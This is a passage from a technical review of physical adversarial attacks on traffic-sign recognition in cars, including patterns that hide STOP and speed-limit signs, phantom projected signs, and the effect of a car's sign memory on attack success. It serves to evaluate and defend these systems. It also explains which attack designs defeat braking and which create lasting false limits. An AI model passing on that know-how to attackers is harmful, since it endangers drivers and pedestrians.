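The attack loses most of its effect between 5 and 15 m, where the car stores the sign. If the attack hid the sign in 50% of frames at 5–10 m instead of 10%, its average rate across distances would rise by only 7 points, but SysHA would double, from 10.5% to 21.6%. An attack that hid the sign in 56.8% of frames at every distance would have a SysHA of 22%.

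The two farthest bands have almost no influence on SysHA, because their hiding rates are close to 1 and SysHA multiplies the rates together. This is useful because a detector may be unable to find even an ordinary sign at 25 m, in which case a 100% hiding rate there doesn't measure the attack's effect. Leaving out everything beyond 20 m would lower the average from 56.8% to 35.3% but leave SysHA unchanged.

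Speed and storage time matter a great deal:

| Time needed to store the sign | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 s | 1.1% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.75 s | 5.0% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 1 s | 10.5% | 15.3% | 20.0% |

Wang, Xie and colleagues report a SysHA of 6.6% for RP2, averaged over these three speeds and 20 values of t, from 0.05 to 1 second in steps of 0.05. Averaging the results of the formula above over the same 60 combinations gives 4.9%.

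The difference probably comes from a rule that Wang, Xie and colleagues add in the text. Where a stretch of length v × t covers parts of several bands, they take the ordinary average of those bands' rates, which raises the result because an ordinary average is higher than a geometric one. Recalculating with the rule gives 6.5% to 6.7%, depending on how one treats the incomplete stretch at the end of the approach, which the rule does not cover. The rule could also explain why they report a SysAA of 98.2% for an appearing version of RP2, although the attack succeeded in 100% of frames between 5 and 10 m. The formula gives exactly 100% whenever one band is at 100%, but averaging across bands can give less.

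Either figure leads to the same judgement of RP2. The bigger problem is that averaging over t gives equal weight to every storage time up to one second, though nobody knows which of them real cars use. Storage times above half a second account for 94% of the 4.9%. The attack practically never keeps a sign out of memory if production cars store it within a quarter of a second, but it does so in 10% to 20% of approaches if they need a full second.

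### Is hiding always harder than appearing?

Wang, Xie and colleagues state a theorem that SysAA is never lower than SysHA if a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same rate in every band. Their proof expands SysAA into a sum over every combination of bands in which the attack could succeed. One term of that sum, success in all bands, is SysHA.

The expansion is correct only when each band contains exactly one chance. It relies on the probabilities of success and failure in a band adding up to 1, which they no longer do once each is raised to a power. For example, with a single band, a success rate of 50% and two chances, both terms are 0.25, so the expansion gives a SysAA of 25%, while the formula gives 75%.

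The theorem itself still holds whenever m is at least 1, and a short proof is available. Let f̄ be the ordinary average of the band rates. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so

SysHA ≤ f̄^m ≤ f̄,

where the last step holds because f̄ is at most 1 and m is at least 1. The same argument applied to the failure rates gives

1 − SysAA ≤ (1 − f̄)^m ≤ 1 − f̄,

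and therefore SysAA ≥ f̄. (Hölder's inequality leads to the same conclusion.) This proves slightly more than the original theorem, since the average frame-level rate always lies between the two measures. It overstates what a hiding attack achieves and understates what an appearing attack achieves.

The theorem can fail when m is below 1. At a rate of 50% with m = 0.5, SysHA is 0.5^0.5 = 71% and SysAA is 29%. On a fast road, m can fall this low. A car at 60 mph that can detect a sign from 20 m and needs one second to store it has m = 0.75. The car passes the sign before it can store anything, so a real sign stays out of memory with or without an attack, and a false sign never gets in. The formulas shift the success rates in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so a tester should not use them when m is below 1. This problem does not affect the 60 combinations behind the published averages,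 which all have m between 1.9 and 54.

The theorem also compares attacks with equal rates and doesn't account for how hard those rates are to reach. Making a pattern that creates a convincing false sign in half of all frames may take much more work than making one that hides a real sign in half of them.

### When failures persist

Multiplying the rates assumes that results in different distance bands are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for a tracker's missed frames. The band rates account for distance, but not for conditions that stay the same during one approach but vary between approaches, such as the angle of the sun, the car's position in its lane or the quality of the print.

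Suppose a pattern always works when the sun is behind the car and never works otherwise, and each case accounts for half of approaches. The frame-level success rate is then 50% in every band. With five chances, the formulas give 3.1% for hiding and 96.9% for appearing, but the true rate for both is 50% and would stay there with a hundred chances.

Real cases lie in between. A simple model has one parameter, the correlation r between outcomes at neighbouring chances. If the attack's success rate is 50% per chance, a success is followed by another with probability 0.5 + 0.5r, and the attack hides the sign at all five chances with probability 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5r)⁴.

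| Correlation between neighbouring chances | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 84.2% |
| 0.8 | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| 1 (same result throughout the approach) | 50% | 50% |

The correlation is probably positive. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that detections close together in time are highly correlated, because a detector tends to repeat its mistakes on similar images. In their example, a laser-based detector lost a dark, distant car for three time steps and then found it again. A tracker that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would lower its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. If it assumed the same average miss rate but expected misses to persist, the estimate would fall only to 87.5%.

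Other evidence is consistent with this but weaker. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trained a monitor to predict from a LiDAR detector's internal activity whether it was missing a road user. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.69 both for the current frame and for a frame 1.5 seconds later. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the monitor could not have predicted the later ones. However, a crowded scene also stays crowded for 1.5 seconds, so the result does not show that the detector kept missing the same object. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested detection of a real STOP sign, partly hidden by a person, as a vehicle approached at 10 and 25 mph. Detection came late, and at 25 mph the failure was systematic enough to create an unsafe condition. Distance explains some of this, and band rates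 would capture that part.

Safety engineers face the same problem when they estimate accident risk from a detector's miss rate. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) studied the case of a stopped car ahead. Their detector ran 10 times a second, and the tracker dropped a car after nine missed frames in a row. They calculated that braking would be interrupted for dangerously long only if the detector missed at least 14 of 55 frames. In ordinary traffic it missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames, or at most 6.7% allowing for sampling error. Assuming that misses were independent from frame to frame, they put the chance of 14 misses at about 1 in 87,000.

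They add that it is reasonable to assume misses are independent when rain causes them, but not when the surface of the other car does, because that surface looks the same in every frame. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it every time. If even one car in a thousand were like that, the chance of a dangerous series of misses would be at least 1 in 1,000, which is 87 times the estimate that assumes independence. A sign with an adversarial pattern is the same kind of unusual object.

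Whatever the correlation between chances, a hiding attack that must succeed at every chance can succeed no more often than it does at its worst one, and an appearing attack that needs only one success will succeed at least as often as it does at its best one. At 25 mph and t = 0.45 seconds, each chance covers one 5 m band of the RP2 profile. If the chances are independent, SysHA is 0.65%. Its upper limit is 10%, the success rate at 5–10 m. If the correlation is positive, the true SysHA lies between these two figures.

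These limits also show that the theorem holds without assuming independence. When hiding and appearing attacks have the same rates, a hiding attack's overall success rate is at most the lowest of them, and an appearing attack's is at least the highest.

### From frames to a stored sign

The formulas use the share of frames in which an attack works as the probability that it works over a whole stretch of frames. This is exact if the detector finds the sign in every frame of the stretch or in none. Otherwise, the probability depends on the car's rule for accepting a sign.

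In this example, 20 frames are divided into five chances of four frames each. The attack has a 50% probability of working in each frame, independently of the others. The table compares three possible rules with the formula.

| What makes the car store a sign | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|
| One detection in any frame | 0.0001% | almost 100% |
| The formulas, with m = 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Four detections in a row, starting at any frame | 52% | 48% |
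| Detections in all four frames of one of the five fixed stretches | 72% | 28% |

The rate per frame is the same in every row, yet hiding ranges from practically impossible to likely. Under the two strict rules, hiding is easier than appearing, which seems to contradict the theorem. The theorem still holds for rates per chance, but a strict rule turns a 50% rate per frame into a rate per chance of 94% for hiding and 6% for appearing, so the two attacks no longer have equal rates per chance.

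Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of dividing the approach into fixed, separate stretches, which is another simplification. A tracker can start counting at any frame, so a run of four detections counts even if it spans two stretches. The division misses those runs and so underestimates how often storage occurs.

Wang, Xie and colleagues had to make this assumption because the acceptance rules of production cars are secret. An engineer who knows the rule can instead run it on the recorded detections. This also accounts for correlation between frames, as long as the frames from each approach are kept together and in order.

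SysHA and SysAA also assume that a car uses location memory after it stores a sign. With time-limited tracking, only the chances to detect the sign within the memory's lifetime before the car passes it count. For example, a car at 25 mph with a one-second memory would have to detect a speed limit sign within about the last 11 m before passing it.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a way to test such a system when recordings are scarce. In a driving simulator, they replaced the cameras and detectors of Baidu's Apollo driving software with a model that switches at random between detecting an object and missing it. One setting controls the overall share of time without a detection, and another controls the average length of a gap, up to 10 seconds. They ran each case at least 30 times. A tester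 could use the same method to vary how long an attack's effect lasts while keeping its frame-level success rate constant.

### Chances that come too late

SysHA counts every chance up to the sign, which suits a dashboard display but includes chances that come too late for braking.

The example car needs 15 m to brake hard from 30 mph, and would need about 10 m from 25 mph. Counting only the bands before those points changes the result for RP2 completely:

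| Speed and storage time | Sign never stored | Sign not stored in time to brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 1 s | 10.5% | 43% |
| 25 mph, 0.5 s | 1.1% | 19% |
| 30 mph, 1 s | 15.3% | 85% |
| 30 mph, 0.5 s | 2.3% | 73% |

RP2 hides the sign best at long range, where it matters most for braking, and an average over the whole 30 m conceals this. The figures apply to an old detector that the attacker could inspect, so they do not predict results for a modern car, and part of the effect at long range may be due to the detector's own limits. They also seem to conflict with the simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues, in which no hiding attack made the car run the sign. That simulation used other measurements and a tracker's acceptance rule, so both results can be right. Still, a low SysHA for the whole approach is not enough to show that a car would stop in time.

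### Reporting a result

A result is most useful to others if they can recalculate it for a different car. The following steps make that possible.

1. Record complete approaches at each speed, with the attack and with an ordinary sign (or, for an appearing attack, with no sign), and keep the frames of each approach together. At 25 mph and 20 frames a second, one approach gives only nine frames per 5 m band, so a single approach cannot establish a band's rate.
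2. Publish the rate for every band, the number of approaches behind it and the rate without the attack. Calculate the margin of error from the number of approaches, because frames from one approach are not independent.
3. State d, v, t and m, and the treatment of stretches that cover several bands. Give a separate result for each value of t instead of an average, and do not use the formulas if m is below 1.
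4. Say whether success concerns the display or braking, and count only the chances that come in time for it.
5. Next to SysHA, give the lowest rate at any chance, and next to SysAA the highest. These are the limits that hold without independence.
6. If the acceptance rule is known, run it on each recorded approach and report the share of approaches in which the attack succeeded. This figure replaces the formulas.
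7. For a production car, report successes and passes as whole numbers, and clear the memory between passes. Ma and colleagues drove past each sign ten times and moved the car away from the site after every pass. Ten successes in ten passes support a true rate of at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

For RP2 at 25 mph, a short report in this form would read: "The attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames over 0–30 m. Its lowest rate in any distance band was 10.0%, at 5–10 m. Assuming independence, SysHA is 1.1% for t = 0.5 s and 10.5% for t = 1 s. For hard braking, counting only 10–30 m, SysHA is 19% and 43%, respectively."

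## Evaluating attacks that hide a sign

If a car remembers signs, an attack that hides a sign has to work every time the car could store the sign, so most such attacks should fail. Two studies report results consistent with this, though memory is not the only possible cause of either result. In one, a simulated car stopped for every STOP sign that carried a published pattern designed to hide it. In the other, such patterns mostly failed on production cars.

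### A simulated car that always stopped

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reproduced three attacks: the RP2 sticker attack from the previous section, SIB from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used video of the printed signs at distances up to 45 m, with at least 400 frames for each distance band, to calculate how often each detector found the sign.

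They then drove a simulated car towards a STOP sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and used these rates to choose at random which frames contained a detection. The detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo, and controls partly from the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot. They ran each setting ten times, from different starting positions.

The table gives the average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The column for an ordinary sign averages the study's band rates in the same way.

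| Attack | Detector | Missed frames, attacked sign | Missed frames, ordinary sign | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

A success rate of 71% with no missed stops is weak evidence that the rest of the car protects against the attack, because YOLO v2 never found an ordinary sign beyond 20 m either, and the pattern added only about five percentage points to its misses. The largest increase, for FTE on YOLO v5, was 15 points.

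Wang, Luo and colleagues note that the tracker was always following the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time, about 15 m from the sign at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLO v3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the sign was easy to track. A car with almost no memory would also have stopped, because its detector was finding the sign when it had to brake. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that memory defeated the attacks.

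The zeros for the two older detectors are also doubtful. The researchers' first table lists no missed stops for any detector at any of the three speeds. But they later limited a comparison to settings in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, and this excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph.

### The distances that matter for braking

To make a car run a STOP sign, an attack has to work only over part of the approach. The near end of this range is the last point at which the car can brake, since a car that detects the sign later will cross the line anyway. The far end is the distance at which the detector starts to find an ordinary sign, because beyond it there is nothing to hide. The near end depends on speed and braking:

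| Speed | Last point for hard braking (6 m/s²) | Last point for comfortable braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned RP2 and FTE for this range and called the method SysAdv. The new patterns concentrated on the sizes at which a sign appears within the range, with more weight on those the camera sees for longer. Within the range, frame-level success rose from 33% to 85% for RP2, from 34% to 66% for FTE on YOLO v3, and from 27% to 57% for FTE on YOLO v5. The effect on the simulated car was much larger:

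| Attack and detector | Speed | Missed stops, original | Missed stops, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The car missed 43 of 60 stops with the redesigned patterns, which the study reports as a rise of about 70 percentage points. Frame-level success, averaged over the whole 45 m, rose by only 17 to 21 points. An engineer who looked only at that average would have thought the new patterns moderately better.

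Speed matters here mainly because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where the patterns work best. The redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 93% to 100% of frames beyond 20 m, but in only 4% between 10 and 15 m. At 25 mph the car could still brake in time from 10 m, and it always stopped. The 10% in the table comes from another version of the pattern, which the researchers adjusted for short range.

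A longer memory would not have helped the car at 35 mph. Between 20 and 25 m, YOLO v5 detected the redesigned sign in 6.6% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of a detection in all of four given consecutive frames is about 1 in 50,000. The tracker would almost never have created a track in time, so it would have had no track to keep in memory.

### Tracker settings and braking

Wang, Luo and colleagues also varied the hit count H, the reserved age R and the braking rate, using FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph. The table shows the share of missed stops.

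| (H, R) | Original, comfortable braking | Original, hard braking | Redesigned, comfortable braking | Redesigned, hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| (4, 6) | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| (4, 40) | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The original attack caused missed stops when the car braked gently. The finding that published attacks had no effect holds only for a car that brakes hard, and passengers would find hard braking at every junction unpleasant.

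The pattern may not have caused all of those missed stops. A car braking comfortably from 35 mph has to start 36 m from the sign, and YOLO v5 detected an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames at that distance. The researchers did not report how often the car missed an ordinary sign at this braking rate, so the share of missed stops caused by the attack is unknown.

R = 40 did not do clearly better than R = 5 or 6, so a long time-limited memory did not seem to protect the car. This is probably because these patterns work best at the start of the approach, before there is a track for R to preserve. With ten runs per setting, though, differences such as two missed stops against four or five could easily be chance.

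### When memory helps and when it has nothing to keep

A more recent outdoor test shows the kind of attack that memory should defeat. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, fixed a SysAdv pattern to a STOP sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 m. They measured how often an undefended YOLO detector failed:

| Distance to sign | Frame-level success of the attack |
|---|---|
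| 12–20 m | no effect |
| 8–12 m | 78% |
| 4–8 m | 100% |
| 1–4 m | 46% |

This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 profile. Wu and colleagues explain that their camera could not capture enough of the pattern's detail from beyond 12 m. A car at 30 mph would therefore see the sign clearly for 0.6 seconds, or 12 frames at 20 frames a second, as it drove from 20 m to 12 m away. A car with location memory that stores the sign in that time would remember it until the car reaches the line. A tracker with R = 5 could drop the sign while the car was still braking for it.

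The same researchers used a short memory as an alarm. Their software tracks each sign, and if a tracked sign vanishes abruptly for three frames, it runs up to ten randomly varied versions of the detector to find it again. The pattern then succeeded in 5.8% of frames on average. Running all ten versions all the time reduced this to 2.5%, but took about 13 times as much computation as the plain detector. The alarm version took 1.03 times as much when nothing was wrong and about five times as much under attack. Like any memory, the alarm can't work until the software has detected and tracked the sign at least once.

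Wu and colleagues also simulated complete stops. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, at least two of them consecutive. It stopped correctly for an ordinary sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the pattern on the sign, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. The researchers also weakened the pattern by matching its brightness more closely to the surroundings. At 40 km/h (25 mph), the undefended car missed over half its stops even with a slightly weakened pattern, and over 10% with the weakest version. The car with the alarm missed no stops up to 35 km/h and rarely missed one at 40 km/h. It did worse at that speed when the detector ran only five to ten times a second, because the tracker then had too few frames to follow the sign.

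In a simulation described in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the rule made hiding the sign even harder, because one sufficiently confident detection was enough to make the car brake steadily. Driving at 85 km/h, the car stopped at an ordinary STOP sign but drove past an attacked one. Hard braking at 6 m/s² from that speed takes about 46 m, so the pattern only had to delay the first such detection until the car was too close to stop.

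*Adversarial Tracking* (2026) argues for testing attacks on the tracker as well as the detector, because attacks can break up real tracks and create false ones. For STOP signs, the test also has to check whether the car stops. In these simulations, a memory rule helped only when the detector found the sign early enough to satisfy the rule.

### Thirty attacks on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran their commercial test on the four cars whose memory they had examined with the show-hide-drive test. Together the cars have five sign-reading functions, two for STOP signs and three for speed limits. The researchers made each of the three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) with two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave six patterns for each function, and 30 combinations in all. They made three runs per combination at 5 mph. An attack failed if the car displayed the sign correctly.

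| Car and sign | Remembered the sign for 60 s | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, STOP | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, STOP | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The two successful patterns worked in every run, and the other 28 combinations failed. In the papers that introduced the attacks, transfer attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average. The study of FTE also reported success against a production car, but Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that such a result does not generalize to other models.

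They then recalculated older results with SysHA, their estimate of how often a hiding attack keeps a sign out of location memory. SIB's frame-level rate of 87.1% became 45.1%, and FTE's 47.5% became 5.2%. If the car had five equal chances to store the sign, these rates would instead become 50% and 2.4%. In their conference slides, the researchers give a recalculated success rate of about 13% for transfer attacks that hide a sign. They also mention an attack design that raised frame-level success by more than 20% but the system-level estimate by only 1%.

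An estimate of 13% is compatible with 2 successes in 30. If each combination had a 13% chance of success, two or fewer of the 30 would succeed about 23% of the time. If each had a 51.6% chance, about 15 should have succeeded. This is the best argument that memory explains the failures, though Wang, Xie and colleagues say only that memory "might be" one major factor.

### Does memory explain the failures?

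The comparison between functions does not fit that explanation well. If memory were the main protection, C1's STOP function should have been the easiest to attack, because it was the only one that forgot the sign, but it resisted all six patterns. With no memory to reduce the 51.6% success rate from the original papers, the chance of all six patterns failing would be 1.3%.

C2 used the same kind of memory for both signs, but two patterns hid the STOP sign from it and none hid the speed limit sign. The difference therefore probably comes from how its detector handles the two signs, or from the patterns. The two successful attacks also show that location memory gives no protection when a pattern works throughout the approach.

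These results do not rule memory out. All six patterns on C1 were tested against the same detector, so they are closer to one observation than to six, and these patterns may not affect that detector. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the 30 combinations, there would have been a 63% chance that both were on functions with memory. Each combination was also run only three times, and an attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%.

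C1 may also have had enough memory for the attack test, so it is not a proven example of a car without useful memory. The show-hide-drive test could not rule out a memory of just under 20 seconds, and a car travelling at 5 mph covers the last 30 m to a sign in about 13 seconds.

The low speed also gives memory more opportunity to help than it would have on a road. If a car can detect a sign from 30 m and needs one second to store it, it has 13.4 chances at 5 mph but only 2.2 at 30 mph. According to SysHA, this changes the expected results a great deal:

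| Success rate at each chance | Hiding success at 5 mph | Hiding success at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6% | 0.01% | 23% |
| 90% | 24% | 79% |

These figures assume that the chances are independent. At walking pace, the view changes little from one second to the next, so neighbouring chances are probably more alike and the real difference is probably smaller. Still, some of the 28 failures might have been successes at 30 mph, so they aren't evidence of safety at that speed.

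Poor transfer is at least as good an explanation. In the 2023 study, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested SIB's pattern for Faster R-CNN using images that SIB's creators had supplied. Their copy of Faster R-CNN had the same design as the one the pattern was made for, but may have been trained differently. The pattern hid the sign in about 47% of frames between 40 and 45 m and in none at any shorter distance. A pattern that can lose nearly all its effect on another version of its target may well have none on an unknown production network.

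Ma and colleagues found a similar loss for the false STOP sign made with the SIB method. YOLO v3, the detector the sign was made for, detected it in 98.6% of simulated cases. Seven other detectors detected it in 0.5% to 20.4% of cases, averaging 5.4%. This was an appearing attack, so its numbers do not apply directly to attacks that hide a sign, but SIB is one of the three methods used on the production cars.

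The 51.6% average in the original papers is a poor guide to production cars for the same reason. It measures transfer between research detectors, which often share designs and public training images, whereas a carmaker's detector may share neither. The car's camera also matters. A pattern cannot affect the network if the camera does not resolve it, as the 12 m limit in the test by Wu and colleagues shows.

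Poor transfer probably accounts for more of the 28 failures than memory does. If an attack does not transfer, that alone is enough to explain its failure, and the only function to which attacks clearly transferred was one with memory. But this judgement rests on only five functions on four cars, and results from one more car could change it.

### Newer tests

*Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest newer result on production cars. The attack places patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source, on a sign. A patch nearly matches the sign's colour by day, but at night the car's own headlights make it bright enough to disturb the recognition system. The attack succeeded at least 60% of the time against a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note.

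This is far above the 7% of combinations that worked in the earlier commercial test. The attack's timing may partly explain the difference. On a dark road, the camera needs the headlights to see the sign, and the same light activates the patch, so the car may never get a clear view to remember. In simulation, the attack still succeeded at least 93.4% of the time at 35 m, where the example car does not yet have to brake for a comfortable stop. The result shows that a recent production car can fail, but we can't tell from the success rate alone whether either car had location memory.

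Tsuruoka and colleagues also tested a defence that puts one polarizing filter on the light source and another on the camera. It stopped at least 75% of attacks that used micro-prism patches, the type common on modern traffic signs. The filters are more promising than a longer memory against a pattern that is active whenever the sign is visible.

Two studies attacked research networks with infrared light, which drivers cannot see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), a camera mounted at the rear-view mirror approached a sign from 30 m at 10 and 30 km/h, and the attack succeeded in 79.8% to 98% of cases. At 30 km/h the approach takes 3.6 seconds, so a car that needs one second to store a correct reading would have 3.6 chances. If the attack succeeded at those rates on each chance, independently of the others, it would prevent a correct reading in 44% to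 93% of approaches. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) tested an infrared display on 12 sign-classification models at distances up to 20 m. A car that had already read the sign from further away could keep the correct reading, so neither study shows how a production car with memory would respond.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Comparing cars with and without memory would take too many cars, and testing one car in more detail is much cheaper. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of functions without memory and 13% of those with it. If each function counts as one observation, a tester would need about two dozen of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

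The tester needs a closed site, a screen that can quickly cover and uncover the sign, and a way to clear the car's memory between runs. The tester first finds the shortest exposure after which the car reliably displays an ordinary sign. This measures the storage time t, which is unknown for every car in the commercial test. The tester then shows the attacked sign for only that long, at one distance per run (for example 40, 30, 20, 15, 10 and 5 m), and covers it again before the car drives past. Each run gives the car one chance to store the sign, so memory cannot combine several chances.

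| Attacked sign | Result if the pattern does not transfer | Result if memory defeats the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One short exposure per run | Car displays it about as often as an ordinary sign | Car often fails to display it |
| Visible for the whole approach at 5 mph | Car displays it | Car displays it |
| Visible for the whole approach at 30 mph | Car displays it | Car displays it less often |

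The commercial test consisted only of runs of the second kind, for which both explanations predict the same result. Short exposures can distinguish the two explanations. If a pattern hid the sign at half of all chances, the car would display the sign in all ten short exposures only 0.1% of the time. Ten runs at each distance are therefore enough to recognize a pattern that has no real effect on the car.

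The tester should also show an ordinary sign for the same time at each distance. Otherwise, if the car cannot read any sign at 40 m, the attack would seem to have worked there. For a speed limit, which the car displays only as it passes the sign, this method works only if the car has location memory. The short exposures take about six hours if each of the two signs is shown in ten three-minute runs at each of six distances.

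The tester can also use these runs to check SysHA directly. The tester interpolates the measured rates between distances, multiplies the rates for all the chances in a full approach, and compares the product with how often the attack succeeds in full approaches to the attacked sign. If it succeeds more often than predicted, its results at neighbouring chances are probably correlated.

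## Evaluating attacks that create or alter a sign

If a car remembers signs, a false sign has to fool it only once, so memory should make appearing attacks more effective. Researchers have shown that false signs can work in a fraction of a second, and that printed ones can work on production cars. But none of the studies below compared the same false sign on cars with and without memory, so the claim that memory strengthens these attacks still rests largely on calculation.

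### Signs that appear for a fraction of a second

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a Ben-Gurion University paper on advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), describes split-second phantom attacks, in which a projector or digital billboard briefly shows a car the image of a sign or a pedestrian. Researchers tested the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera and display that only informs the driver, and the Tesla Model X, which can also brake by itself. Phantom signs made the Mobileye display false notifications, and a STOP sign hidden in a billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop in the road.

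The team's publications and the press give slightly different figures for how long a sign had to appear:

| System | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO, projector test | 100 ms | Enough for a false notification, while shorter exposures failed |
| Mobileye 630, press figure | 125 ms | Enough for a false notification |
| Tesla Model X, press figure | about 420 ms | Detected reliably |
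| Tesla Model X, billboard demonstration | 500 ms | Car stopped |

The first figure comes from *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, who suspected that the camera's frame rate set the limit. The two press figures appear in *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a magazine article that Ben-Gurion University republished. Kaspersky rounds the Tesla figure to 400 ms. The difference between 100 and 125 ms is unimportant. The team timed the Tesla with a projector running at 24 frames a second, which can change an exposure only in steps of 42 ms.

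The Tesla figures conflict more seriously. According to the project's website, a 125 ms STOP sign stopped the car, but *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a sign that lasted nine frames, or 500 ms. The longer figure is safer to use, but it is also uncertain, because nine frames last 500 ms only at 18 frames a second. At the more usual 24, they would last 375 ms.

Neither the Mobileye paper nor the Tesla demonstration reports how long the effect lasted after the image disappeared. However, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² loses only 3 m/s in half a second, so unless the Tesla was travelling below about 7 mph, it must have kept braking after the sign had gone. The cause could be a two-second track, a location memory, or a planner that completes any stop it has begun. The demonstration describes one stop and no run with the unaltered advertisement, so it shows that the attack can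 work but not how often.

These experiments also help with a gap in the SysHA and SysAA estimates, which depend on the time t a car needs to accept a sign. Tests on newer cars showed only that t was at most one second. The phantom figures suggest that it can be much shorter, at least for a clear image. (The screen in the Tesla timing test was only 2 m from the car.) For the example car, which can detect a sign over 46 m at 30 mph, the formulas give:

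| Time needed to accept a sign | Chances in one approach | Success of a false sign that works at 10% of chances | Success of a hiding attack that works at 90% of chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.4 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.42 s | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.125 s | 27.5 | 94% | 6% |

This table assumes independent chances and a location memory, which nobody has demonstrated in either product. If both assumptions hold, a car that accepts signs as quickly as the Mobileye would store even a very unreliable false sign on nearly every approach.

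The Mobileye tests also show how little such a device may check. Nassi and colleagues drove a car fitted with a Mobileye device at about 25 km/h towards a projected speed limit sign. The device accepted signs in the wrong colours, even black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes. The sign had to be at least 16 cm across, and the device detected it from roughly 5 to 16 m away. In a later demonstration, a projector on a drone made the device show a 90 km/h limit on a 30 km/h city road. *bAdvertisement* (2022) extended the work to printed advertisements, which need no projector and stay in view for the whole approach.

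### Why a display needs less than a stop

A detection range of 5 to 16 m is enough for a false notification but mostly too short for a false stop. The example car needs 15 m to brake hard from 30 mph and 26 m to brake comfortably. A false STOP sign will stop the car only if it appears early enough and the car remembers it until braking is finished. A dashboard symbol needs only one accepted detection at any distance.

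Suppose a false STOP sign appears for four frames and then vanishes, and the car accepts a sign after four detections. The result depends on where the sign appears and on the car's memory:

| Memory | False sign first appears at 40 m | False sign first appears at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Track with R = 6 | The track expires at 34 m, before the car would start to brake | The symbol appears for 0.3 seconds |
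| Track with R = 40 | The car brakes comfortably for 1.1 seconds, slows to about 21 mph, then drives on | The symbol appears until the car passes, but the car cannot stop in time |
| Location memory | The car stops | The symbol appears until the car passes, but the car cannot stop in time |

Memory amplifies the attack most clearly in the first column, where the same 0.2-second attack causes no reaction, a brief slowdown or a full stop, depending only on the car's memory. In the second column, a longer memory affects only the display, because the attack comes too late for the car to stop at the line. If the planner braked hard anyway, the car would cross the line at about 20 mph, and the sudden slowdown could still surprise the driver behind.

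Among the cases here, memory could help an attacker most with a false speed limit. A false limit is as useful to the attacker if the car accepts it at 5 m as at 50 m, and the car may then keep it for minutes. With the five-minute timer in Volvo's V90, a false limit accepted after a 0.2-second attack could stay on display 1,500 times as long as the attack lasted. If the cruise control followed the displayed limit, the car would also drive at the wrong speed for that time. No one has published a test of this on a V90, and the car might reject a limit that disagreed with its map.

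### Printed false signs on production cars

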